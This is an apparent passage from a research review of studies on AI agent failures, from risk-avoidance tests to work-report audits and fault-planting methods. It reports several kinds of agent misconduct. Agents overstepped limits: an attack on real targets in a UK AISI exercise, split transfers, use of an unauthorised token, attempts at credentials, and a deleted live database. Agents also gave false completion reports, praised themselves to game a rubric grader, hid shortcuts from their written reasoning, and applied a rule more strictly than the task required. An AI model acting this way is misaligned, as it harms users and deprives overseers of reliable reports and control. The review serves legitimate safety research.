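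Rechecking after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the models' text. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model at its first answer, it wrote about 30% less, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the rechecking had some value.

A model can also change its answer without improving it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on an open-ended task, and tests whether the second attempt fails in the same way as the first. If it does, the model has revised its work without identifying the error.

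### Knowing a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what models know about risks with how they act as agents. In one scenario, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Tang and colleagues turned each of 328 such cases into three tests.

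| Test | What the model does | Pass rate across models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reads a short general description and judges whether the action is risky | Above 98% | Above 98% |
| Identification | Reads the full record of the agent's actions and judges whether it is risky | 60.3% to 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | Takes over just before the risky action and continues the job | 4.8% to 25.6% | 13.3% |

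A model could get a perfect knowledge score without being able to tell risky cases from safe ones, because every case was risky and it could answer "yes" to all of them. The execution scores are low partly because Tang and colleagues started with runs in which an agent had already done something risky, and passed a model only if another model gave its actions the highest safety score. The scores therefore don't show that agents act unsafely in 87% of ordinary jobs.

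Models often failed to avoid risks they could recognize. Tang and colleagues tested eight models with and without safety guidelines in the agent's instructions, and adding the guidelines raised the average pass rate from 14.0% to 45.3%. The models could evidently act more safely than they did without a reminder.

Tang and colleagues' own remedy worked better. Before the agent acts, one step rewrites the situation as a general description, like those in the knowledge test. The same underlying model then checks the proposed action for risks, and if it finds any, the agent must propose something else. The average pass rate rose to 69.3%. They describe this as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the rise in percentage points. The share of runs that failed fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a relative reduction of about 64%. The pass rate measures only safety, so a check that rejected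 every action could also score well while preventing the agent from doing its job.

The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in the more generally capable models, but the sample is too small to predict how later models would behave.

### An attack the model called harmful

A similar gap appeared in a much more capable model in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected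 real people and organizations. In the worst case it tried to attack a real software project, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations and asked the model about the situation directly. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said attacking would harm real people. UK AISI found that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

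Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. This resembles an agent that writes "backup verified" without checking the backup and then deletes the database. The replays cannot establish that this reasoning caused the attacks, since the model might have attacked anyway and supplied the reasoning as a justification.

The targets in the replays were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, though for bad reasons. The people in the original incident were real, so that excuse does not apply there. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much safer they would be outside a test.

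### The same request with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to vary only whether a model could act. They asked two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to move money in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

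In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer. Without the tool, the model refused and cited the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000.

Llama never proposed breaking the rules when it could only write. When it had the tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the user described the transfer. The rate was highest when the user called the transfer an internal adjustment and lowest when the user described an emergency. The limit was the same in every case, so the agent's compliance depended heavily on wording. We would expect this if familiar cues, rather than the rule itself, made the agent cautious.

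Mistral's results are more mixed. It never broke the rules on plain requests, with or without the tool, but it broke them on 76% of internal adjustments when it had the tool. The paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly without tools, but the detailed results show that Mistral's advice broke the rules in 18% of emergency requests, both with and without the tool.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. A model without tools can break the rules only by giving bad advice, and giving a model a transfer tool suggests that the user expects a transfer. Both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

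Yu and colleagues also conclude that blocking harmful actions hides many attempts, but their figures may not support this. Their evidence is a group of runs in which Llama attempted violations 82% of the time but completed them only 41% of the time. Half of these runs took place in a version of the bank that blocked nothing. With 50 runs in each version, 41 attempts in each would add up to 82 attempts in 100 runs, of which only the 41 in the version without blocking would succeed. The gap may therefore reflect only the way they counted.

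### What a written rules file changes

Companies often give coding agents their rules in a text file that the agents read at the start of a job. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents and compared it with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri also tested three of the agents with temptations, such as a command that would complete the job by destroying data, and added a relevant rule to the file for these tests.

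The rules file did not make the agents ask for permission more often. They asked before the destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the rules file, 11 of 15 with no file, and 9 of 15 with the neutral file. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Dhuri had also planned to measure how often agents took forbidden actions when nothing blocked them. But a script error applied a filter to those actions in every run with the rules file or with no file, except in a test about installing a suspicious software package. Agents tried to get past the filter in 2 of 45 runs with the rules file and 3 of 45 with no file. The filter blocked every attempt, so the study cannot establish whether the file alone would have prevented harm.

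The rules file did seem to change one agent's conduct. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found an access token that nobody had given it for the job. It used the token on the service in all five runs with no file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited this, no such token reached the service, although the filter blocked one attempt. Five runs per version are too few to be sure, but the result with the neutral file makes it less likely that simply having a file caused the change.

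Another agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, applied a rule more broadly than the task asked. The rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that a program would not process the same payment twice. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the program where the task had not, and the program then rejected the test requests, which had no key. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The rules file also included instructions to do exactly what the task asked, but to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was ambiguous. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

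This is much like the double bind Dekker describes for human workers. It also means a stricter rule can change an agent's behavior without making the agent more careful in the way the rule's writer intended.

### An agent that could repeat the rule it broke

In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive function, and the filter refused all of them. In its final message, the agent cited the rule that a second person must confirm any destructive action, though it had not asked for confirmation before sending the requests.

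In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported a similar failure outside the laboratory. A coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent said it had ignored the instruction. Lemkin later restored the data.

The agent's answer shows that it could still repeat the instruction after the deletion, but not whether or how the instruction affected its decision to delete. Its account of its own motives is also weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation from the record of the session. One case cannot show how often agents act against their instructions. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

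### When agents should stop

In these cases the agent had a rule or a piece of general knowledge. Putting an obstacle in an agent's way tests more directly whether a failed check stops it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Stop*, using eight models and 102 programming tasks that the agents could normally attempt without outside help. They introduced twelve obstacles of four kinds and gave each agent up to 80 steps.

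| Obstacle | Example | Fitting response | Runs ending with it, lowest to highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | A command fails once, then works | Try again and finish the repair | 85% to 99% | 93% |
| Persistent barrier | The agent has no permission to edit the code | Stop and report the work as unverified | 3% to 97% | 51% |
| Limit on verification | The agent can edit the code but cannot read the tests | Save the repair and report it as unverified | 12% to 60% | 44% |
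| Task mismatch | The reported bug is not there | Leave the code alone and report that | 0% to 30% | 11% |

The scores depend on how the agent ended the job, not on whether its repair worked. The agents did best when the right response was to keep going and worst when it was to do nothing. This is consistent with the prediction that agents do well when a situation resembles their training, since programming agents probably see many temporary errors in training and few reports of bugs that do not exist.

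Chen and colleagues defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it could reasonably conclude that it needed outside help. For a locked file, for example, the agent had to see a refused edit, and either evidence of who owned the file or a refused attempt to change its permissions. When barriers were persistent, agents had observed enough to conclude this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about seven or eight steps. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and in 33.5% of runs they continued until they had used all 80 steps.

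Some agents became less careful as they continued. In 3.8% of runs, an agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or reading protected credentials. In each of these runs, the agent made at least one such attempt after it had enough evidence to stop.

The models varied widely around these averages. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up their steps at a persistent barrier, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 90% of runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B gave the fitting response to persistent barriers most often, in 97% of runs, even though it solved only 43% of the unaltered tasks, the lowest share of the eight models.

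Results also varied with what limited verification. Agents that lost their connection to the test system after editing the code ended appropriately in 79% of runs, but agents that could not read the test files did so in only 12%. Losing the connection stops all work, whereas an agent with locked tests can run some other check and mark its repair as verified. Chen and colleagues could not determine whether most of these claims of verification were true, so the 12% does not measure dishonesty.

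The agents could already finish a job and mark it as unverified. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing a problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. Among runs that met a persistent barrier, the share that used all 80 steps fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. Unsafe attempts fell from about 4% of runs to under 1%.

With this tool, an agent's discrimination score for deciding when to stop is the share of persistent barriers at which it asks for help minus the share of temporary faults at which it does. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for help at 90.8% of the barriers and never when a connection failed twice and then recovered, so it scored about 0.91. GPT-5.6 Terra asked at 93.7% of the barriers but also asked for help in 9 of 102 runs with that temporary fault, so it scored about 0.85. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored only about 0.20 because it rarely used the tool. Some agents therefore do change their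 next action after a failure, at least when they have a clear way to ask for help.

Chen and colleagues also paired Qwen3-Coder 30B with a simple program that checked for signs of a barrier. When the program found them, it listed the errors the agent had already seen, prompted the agent to review what work was still possible, and supplied a partly completed request for help. On a different set of tasks with persistent barriers, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. The agent already had the facts but often did not act on them until the program put them together.

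### Imitation, reward or lack of skill

Most of these studies cannot attribute the failures to imitation, because they tested finished models that had been trained in several ways. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If only a repair that passes its tests is rewarded, an agent that correctly stops at a locked file gets nothing. Chen and colleagues blame this kind of training for their agents' persistence, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. Imitation could teach the same habit if the demonstrations include only successful jobs.

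Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The training raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points, but increased the benefit of rechecking them by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Training models to imitate solutions with more successful corrections had not made them better at correcting themselves either, so imitation alone cannot explain weak checking.

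Lack of skill explains some failures. A model that reads a full record and does not see the risk may not understand the situation, and Tang and colleagues' models failed to identify about a fifth of the risks. But lack of skill is a poor explanation when a reminder or a new tool improves the same model's conduct, because the model already had at least some of the ability it needed and was not using it.

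To test the effect of imitation alone, a developer could train two copies of one model on demonstrations of the same jobs. In one set of demonstrations every check would pass, and in the other some checks would fail and the operator would stop. If only the second copy learned to stop after a bad result, the demonstrations would have caused the difference. Kovalenko and Redchych came closest to this experiment when they compared agents before and after fine-tuning, but they measured whether the agents asked permission in an unfamiliar online shop, not whether the agents stopped when a check failed.

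## Agent reports that claim more than the work established

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a work report on what it did and what it established. A developer may read nothing else before accepting the work, and an agent that continues the job later may rely on it too. The third prediction was that agents trained on operators' records would report checks they had not made. Researchers can test this by comparing the report with what happened, as they did with surgical checklists. This is easier with agents because the software around an agent logs its commands and their output, whereas the hospitals had to send observers.

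### Work reports compared with logs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, made this comparison for programming agents. They randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and agents that the developers had agreed to make public. They took one report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that described work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and a second verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it conflicted with the log or went further than the log could support, but not merely because a test was missing.

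Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were accurate, however. Yang and colleagues tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and its published error rates imply that about 484 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. If every claim were equally likely to be unfaithful, about three-quarters of reports with six claims would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual share was about half that, so the unfaithful claims were concentrated in some of the reports, perhaps the longest ones.

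The sample is narrow because the developers worked in public and chose to log their sessions. Anthropic's Claude models also produced about 95% of SWE-chat's annotated responses, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether some claims were true, so the actual share of reports with a false claim could be higher.

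### What the agents got wrong

Yang and colleagues collected claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of them.

| Category | Type of error | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Called the work complete when a required part was missing | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Promised behavior under a condition the program did not handle | 71 | 20.9% |
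| | Treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Wrong result of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| | Wrong account of which actions it took | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Wrong quantity | 11 | 3.2% |
| Faulty explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 | 7.4% |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | 5.0% |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Wrong object, such as a different page or service | 13 | 3.8% |
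| | Wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| | Wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |

Some claims belong to more than one row. Only 13 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken, and not all of those were about checks. This weakly supports the prediction that agents would often report checks they had not made.

It is not strong evidence against the prediction either, because users challenge only the false claims they notice. A developer who restarts a program finds out at once that it still crashes, but if the agent skipped a check and the program works, the developer has no reason to object. Omitted verifications in Dismukes and Berman's cockpit study almost always went uncorrected, probably for the same reason. Invented checks therefore likely make up more than 3.8% of false claims. The 435 randomly chosen reports avoid this bias, but the breakdown by type covers only the challenged claims.

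### Real checks that did not support the conclusion

In one session, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes waiting for approval, which conflicted with newer code. The agent merged the two versions and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request took its code from a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded the merged code to a new branch of the main project, so the pull request had not been updated.

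The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading to a different branch name, which changed nothing, and eventually found the contributor's copy. It uploaded the merged code there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. The 225 tests were real and may have been good at catching faulty code, but they could not detect this fault because they would have passed wherever the agent uploaded the code.

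Another user had a plugin that made OpenCode, a programming tool, hang at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the software the plugin normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, OpenCode still hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the plugin initialized with a mock client and that startup in OpenCode still needed to be checked.

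Agents can also misread a real result. One reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but the check had examined the previous version. Another ran a program that looks for coding errors, but kept only the lines of output containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

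These cases differ from tick-box compliance, in which a nurse, for example, ticks a box for a check nobody made. The agent that ran 225 tests had done the check but drew a conclusion the check could not support. An auditor who asked only whether the tests had been run would have passed its report. The equivalent in the database example is an agent that opens a backup, sees yesterday's date, and writes that the data are safe, when the backup belongs to a different database. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to ask what the check could have detected.

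Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes. Some of that time went to finishing work the agent had already called complete.

### When a repair changes what the test measures

An agent can also pass the right test without fixing the problem. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a widely used web framework. Programs often hold output in memory, and a "flush" command sends it on immediately. In one part of Django, this command had no effect.

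The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left the flush command broken and instead made the program flush after every write. The official test writes text, calls the flush command, writes more text, and checks whether a flush happened at any point. The model's change passed, and the agent claimed a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called the command by itself, nothing happened. The change also caused a crash with a kind of output that had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command properly and also passed, so the official test could not distinguish the two changes.

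In a second case, an agent claimed a fix although neither of the requested sets of tests had run. Its own edit had broken a function that the testing program needed to start. Both models are small, and these are single cases, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Gao also gave two models the results of finished checks and asked them to report what the results established. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but only 95 of the 128 outputs stated both the facts and the scope of the conclusion correctly. Sixteen misreported facts and eleven others claimed more than the evidence allowed, and a grader that checked only the verdicts would have missed all 27 errors.

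### Completion claims in other settings

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Six of 42 reports on agents built from scratch, and three of 19 on improved agents, contained a claim of completion that the records contradicted. These shares, about 15%, are lower than Yang and colleagues' 37%, but *AgentSWE* did not count claims that merely lacked support. When an agent's report admitted partial failure, the records never contradicted it.

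Some of the agents they built had the same problem. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended agent, the new agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One agent, meant to document the effects of software changes, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden test and still declared its run complete.

A builder could score well on the examples it was shown and still be wrong to call the job done. For each agent they built from scratch, the builders could see two example cases. Eleven runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on these examples, but those agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases that covered more of the request.

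Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined a larger sample of 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, in which agents handled requests such as refunds. Agents failed 1,730 times, according to a program that compared the final state of the system with the correct one. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% of those in retail tasks. Of all the conversations, 616 (about 6%) ended with a false claim of success.

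In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, only 3% of failures ended this way. The customer's checks could perhaps have helped an agent learn that the problem remained before it wrote its closing message. The telecom tasks may also have differed in other ways, and Advani says more settings like this are needed to establish the cause.

It is harder to tell whether agents' reports are getting worse. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 20,574 programming sessions and identified 16,118 problems that a developer had objected to or corrected, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. From February 2025 to April 2026, problems per user message fell, while the share involving inaccurate reports rose.

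Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of problems, but the total fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Part of the rise in share may reflect a shift from agents inside code editors to agents that developers run from a command line. Inaccurate reports made up 20.36% of the problems with editor agents and 26.66% with command-line agents. But command-line sessions had far fewer problems per message (0.051 compared with 0.132), which works out to roughly 14 inaccurate reports per 1,000 messages for command-line agents and 27 for editor agents. Within each group, the rise in share could be due to chance. False reporting may have declined more slowly than other errors.

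### How grading can teach overclaiming

Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a grader compares several attempts at the same task, and training favors the higher-scoring ones.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and all of them fail, but in two it writes "tests: pass" anyway. If an automated grader only searches the report for those words, these two attempts score 1 and the six honest ones score 0. Training then makes the model more likely to claim falsely that the tests passed. A grader that ran the tests itself would give all eight a 0.

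Developers often use another language model as the grader, and it can make a similar mistake. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. They rated conversations with confident closing words 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Making the judges go through a checklist of completion criteria did not solve the problem. Wang, Qian and colleagues had a model review the source code of the agents built from scratch. With the weakest builder excluded, its code scores averaged 44.2 for agents that scored zero in the hidden tests and 45.8 for the rest.

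A rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, is supposed to make a model's judgments more careful. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and gⱼ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where the lower sum includes only positive weights, since some criteria subtract points for mistakes. One criterion might be that the agent verified the backup before deleting the database. A judge that sees only the agent's written account may set g to 1 because of the words "backup verified". The agent then earns as much for the words as for the check.

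*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and the judge's biases, including a preference for answers that assert their own quality. Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by exploiting the biases, and we can't tell which from the score alone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore has a second, stronger judge grade the same answers during training, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

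The clearest example comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer science questions, with a judge grading the answers against a rubric. Before this training, some models learned to imitate finished answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric. Others wrote their own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, also shown the rubric, gave for each next word. The researchers then searched the answers for references to the rubric and for praise of the answer's own correctness, structure or length. They had the judge regrade the answers containing such claims, with an instruction not to give credit for the claims alone.

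| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | Prepared on finished answers | Guided while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with rubric references or self-praise | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. A model trained on finished answers described the steps a derivation would contain, wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a model from the other group that wrote out equations.

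In the main comparison, models trained by the first method scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same kind of question, so not all of them dropped to 0.404. A different judge graded that comparison, and it had to quote supporting text before giving credit. The size of the problem therefore depends on which version of a model one tests or who grades it.

A stricter judge helps only with what the rubric covers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred a trained model's answers when using the rubric, but the original model's when comparing overall quality without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) credits this finding to Mahmoud and colleagues, and notes that the gains were mostly on criteria about completeness or whether something was present. A model can meet such criteria, like boxes on a checklist, by adding material, even if the answer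 becomes less accurate or less relevant.

Self-praise does not persuade every judge. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which fixed, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against a strong model's answers.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Graders can also teach a model to leave things out. In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It had analyzed the run to estimate the effect of such training. One concern was shortcuts, ways to get a good score without doing the task properly. Under this pressure, the model could take fewer shortcuts or write about them less.

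Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the model by the language in its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

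Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. The aircraft mechanics Dekker described responded to enforcement much as the model responded to this pressure.

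### Whether imitation or reward is the cause

An agent can overclaim without having either bad habit. The agent that uploaded code to the wrong place may have misunderstood how the pull request worked. But random misunderstandings should sometimes make an agent understate its work, and all nine contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* wrongly claimed the work was complete.

Imitation and reward could both produce that pattern. Developers often keep only successful demonstrations, which end with a statement that the job is done. A model that imitates them will tend to end its own reports the same way. A grader that rewards confident endings would also encourage this. As with agents that ignore failed checks, studies of finished models cannot separate these causes.

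Experiments that follow a model through training are more informative, and they suggest that overclaiming grows because it is rewarded. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, self-praise and references to the rubric became increasingly common during reinforcement learning. In Google's run, the model became less open when the grader could see its reasoning, but a similar model did not become less open when its reasoning was hidden from the grader. Imitation alone would not explain why the behavior depended on what the grader saw.

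Imitation still matters, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning after both kinds of preparation, and only the models that had imitated finished answers came to praise themselves in most of their responses. The larger model had written those finished answers to satisfy the rubric, so they may have contained some of the language that the judge later rewarded. Imitation can also teach a model to make a false statement without any reward. Kovalenko and Redchych's agent learned to deny having a tool it had been given by imitating stock refusals.

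Some evidence points the other way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from the initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it holds for other companies' models. Honesty in work reports may also come from different stages of training than the properties the team studied.

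None of these experiments followed a coding agent's work reports through training, so the evidence for reward as a cause comes from science answers and written reasoning. Differences between current models suggest that developers have considerable control over related behavior. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which agents could take shortcuts to fool the scoring system. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

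## Telling a real check from a displayed one, and training for the real one

An agent's log and final report can look careful even when its checks achieve nothing, so a developer has to see what the agent does when something is wrong. Waiting for real faults would take too long. If one backup in 1,000 is missing, the agent would have to handle about 100,000 deletion requests to encounter 100 missing backups. Creating the fault in a copy of the system is quicker and safer.

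### The same job with and without a fault

The developer makes two copies of the environment, with the same request, instructions, tools and database. One copy has a good backup and the other has none, and the agent can find out which copy it is in only by looking for the backup. The developer runs the agent 100 times in each copy and records whether the database still exists afterwards, regardless of what the agent wrote.

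If two agents each list the database's contents, run the command that displays the backup, and write a sentence about why a backup matters, they will look equally careful in their logs.

| | Stops in 100 runs with no backup | Stops in 100 runs with a good backup | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 84 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 9 | 4 | 0.05 |

With this many runs, the margin of error on Agent B's score is about 0.07 either way, so its check may not tell good backups from bad ones at all. Without the runs that had a good backup, the developer would credit Agent B with nine catches.

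Agent A's check works, but when faults are rare, most of its stops are false alarms. In 1,000 deletions with ten missing backups, it would catch about eight of the ten and also halt about 40 deletions that were fine. Roughly five in six stops would be unnecessary, and the person reviewing them might start approving them without looking.

The two copies must differ only in the fault. If the database without a backup also has an odd name, the agent may be responding to the name. An agent that recognizes a test may also check more carefully than it would in real use, a concern that also arose in UK AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A good score on missing backups does not establish that the agent will catch a backup on the wrong disk, so that fault needs its own pair of copies.

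In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied a looser version of this test to monitors, which are models that review each action an agent proposes and can halt it. They matched 327 harmful runs with safe runs of the same task. Before any special training, a small model flagged 91% of the harmful runs but also 56% of the safe ones. It flagged only the harmful run in 36.4% of pairs and only the safe run in 1.5%. Its discrimination was the difference between these rates, 0.364 − 0.015, or about 0.35. Pairs in which it flagged both runs or neither add nothing to this measure.

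### Planted faults in human work

Employers can test people in a similar way by planting known faults among routine cases. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets less rare, measures screeners' performance, and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

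Planted targets may also help people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. One picture in ten contained a T. In some sessions, the researchers mixed 50 extra pictures into 250 ordinary ones. Each extra picture contained a T, which the computer circled after the student answered. In those sessions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms remained rare. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planted targets reduced the miss rate in the ordinary pictures from 32.0% to 24.4%.

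The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often but did not inspect significantly more items before giving up, which may explain the difference. An airport that planted only pictures of guns might therefore improve its screeners' detection of guns but not of explosives, although bags are much more complicated than letters.

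Whether planted targets leave false alarms unchanged is less certain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase with either bursts or scattered targets.

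Planting faults to test human checkers changes how they check, because faults start to seem more common. An agent that starts each test in a fresh session changes only if the developer trains it on the results.

That training could have the same limit as the planted letters. Kovalenko and Redchych's agent learned to ask permission in a simulated office but often failed to ask in an online shop, which suggests that agents can also tie a habit to the cases they practiced. A developer can test for this by leaving one kind of fault out of the training. If an agent trained on old and undersized backups also stops when the backup is on the wrong disk, it has learned something about what a backup is for. If it stops only for old dates and small files, the developer has to plant more kinds of fault, and the agent will still be weak on any kind nobody thought of.

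### Demonstrations in which the operator stops

Demonstrations of routine work rarely show a check failing, so a developer can add some that do. A useful one includes the output the operator saw and explains why it mattered. For example, the operator might write that the newest backup is two years old, that customers changed the data yesterday, and that deleting the database would lose two years of changes. The developer should also include a demonstration of the same job in which the backup is from last night and the operator goes ahead, because otherwise the model could learn to stop at every deletion.

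A small number of such examples can have a large effect. In September 2026, Kang, Yin and colleagues, in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They had 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks and 460 in which the agent avoided a hazard, such as a fake login page, and still finished the job. In another 81, the agent refused because the request was harmful or could not be carried out safely. They compared several mixtures of these demonstrations, keeping the amount of training the same.

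| Demonstrations | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals made up only 3% of the full set, but without them the agent avoided 13.0% of attacks instead of 66.3%. Adding more refusals in place of the avoided hazards did not prevent more attacks, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 6.5 percentage points.

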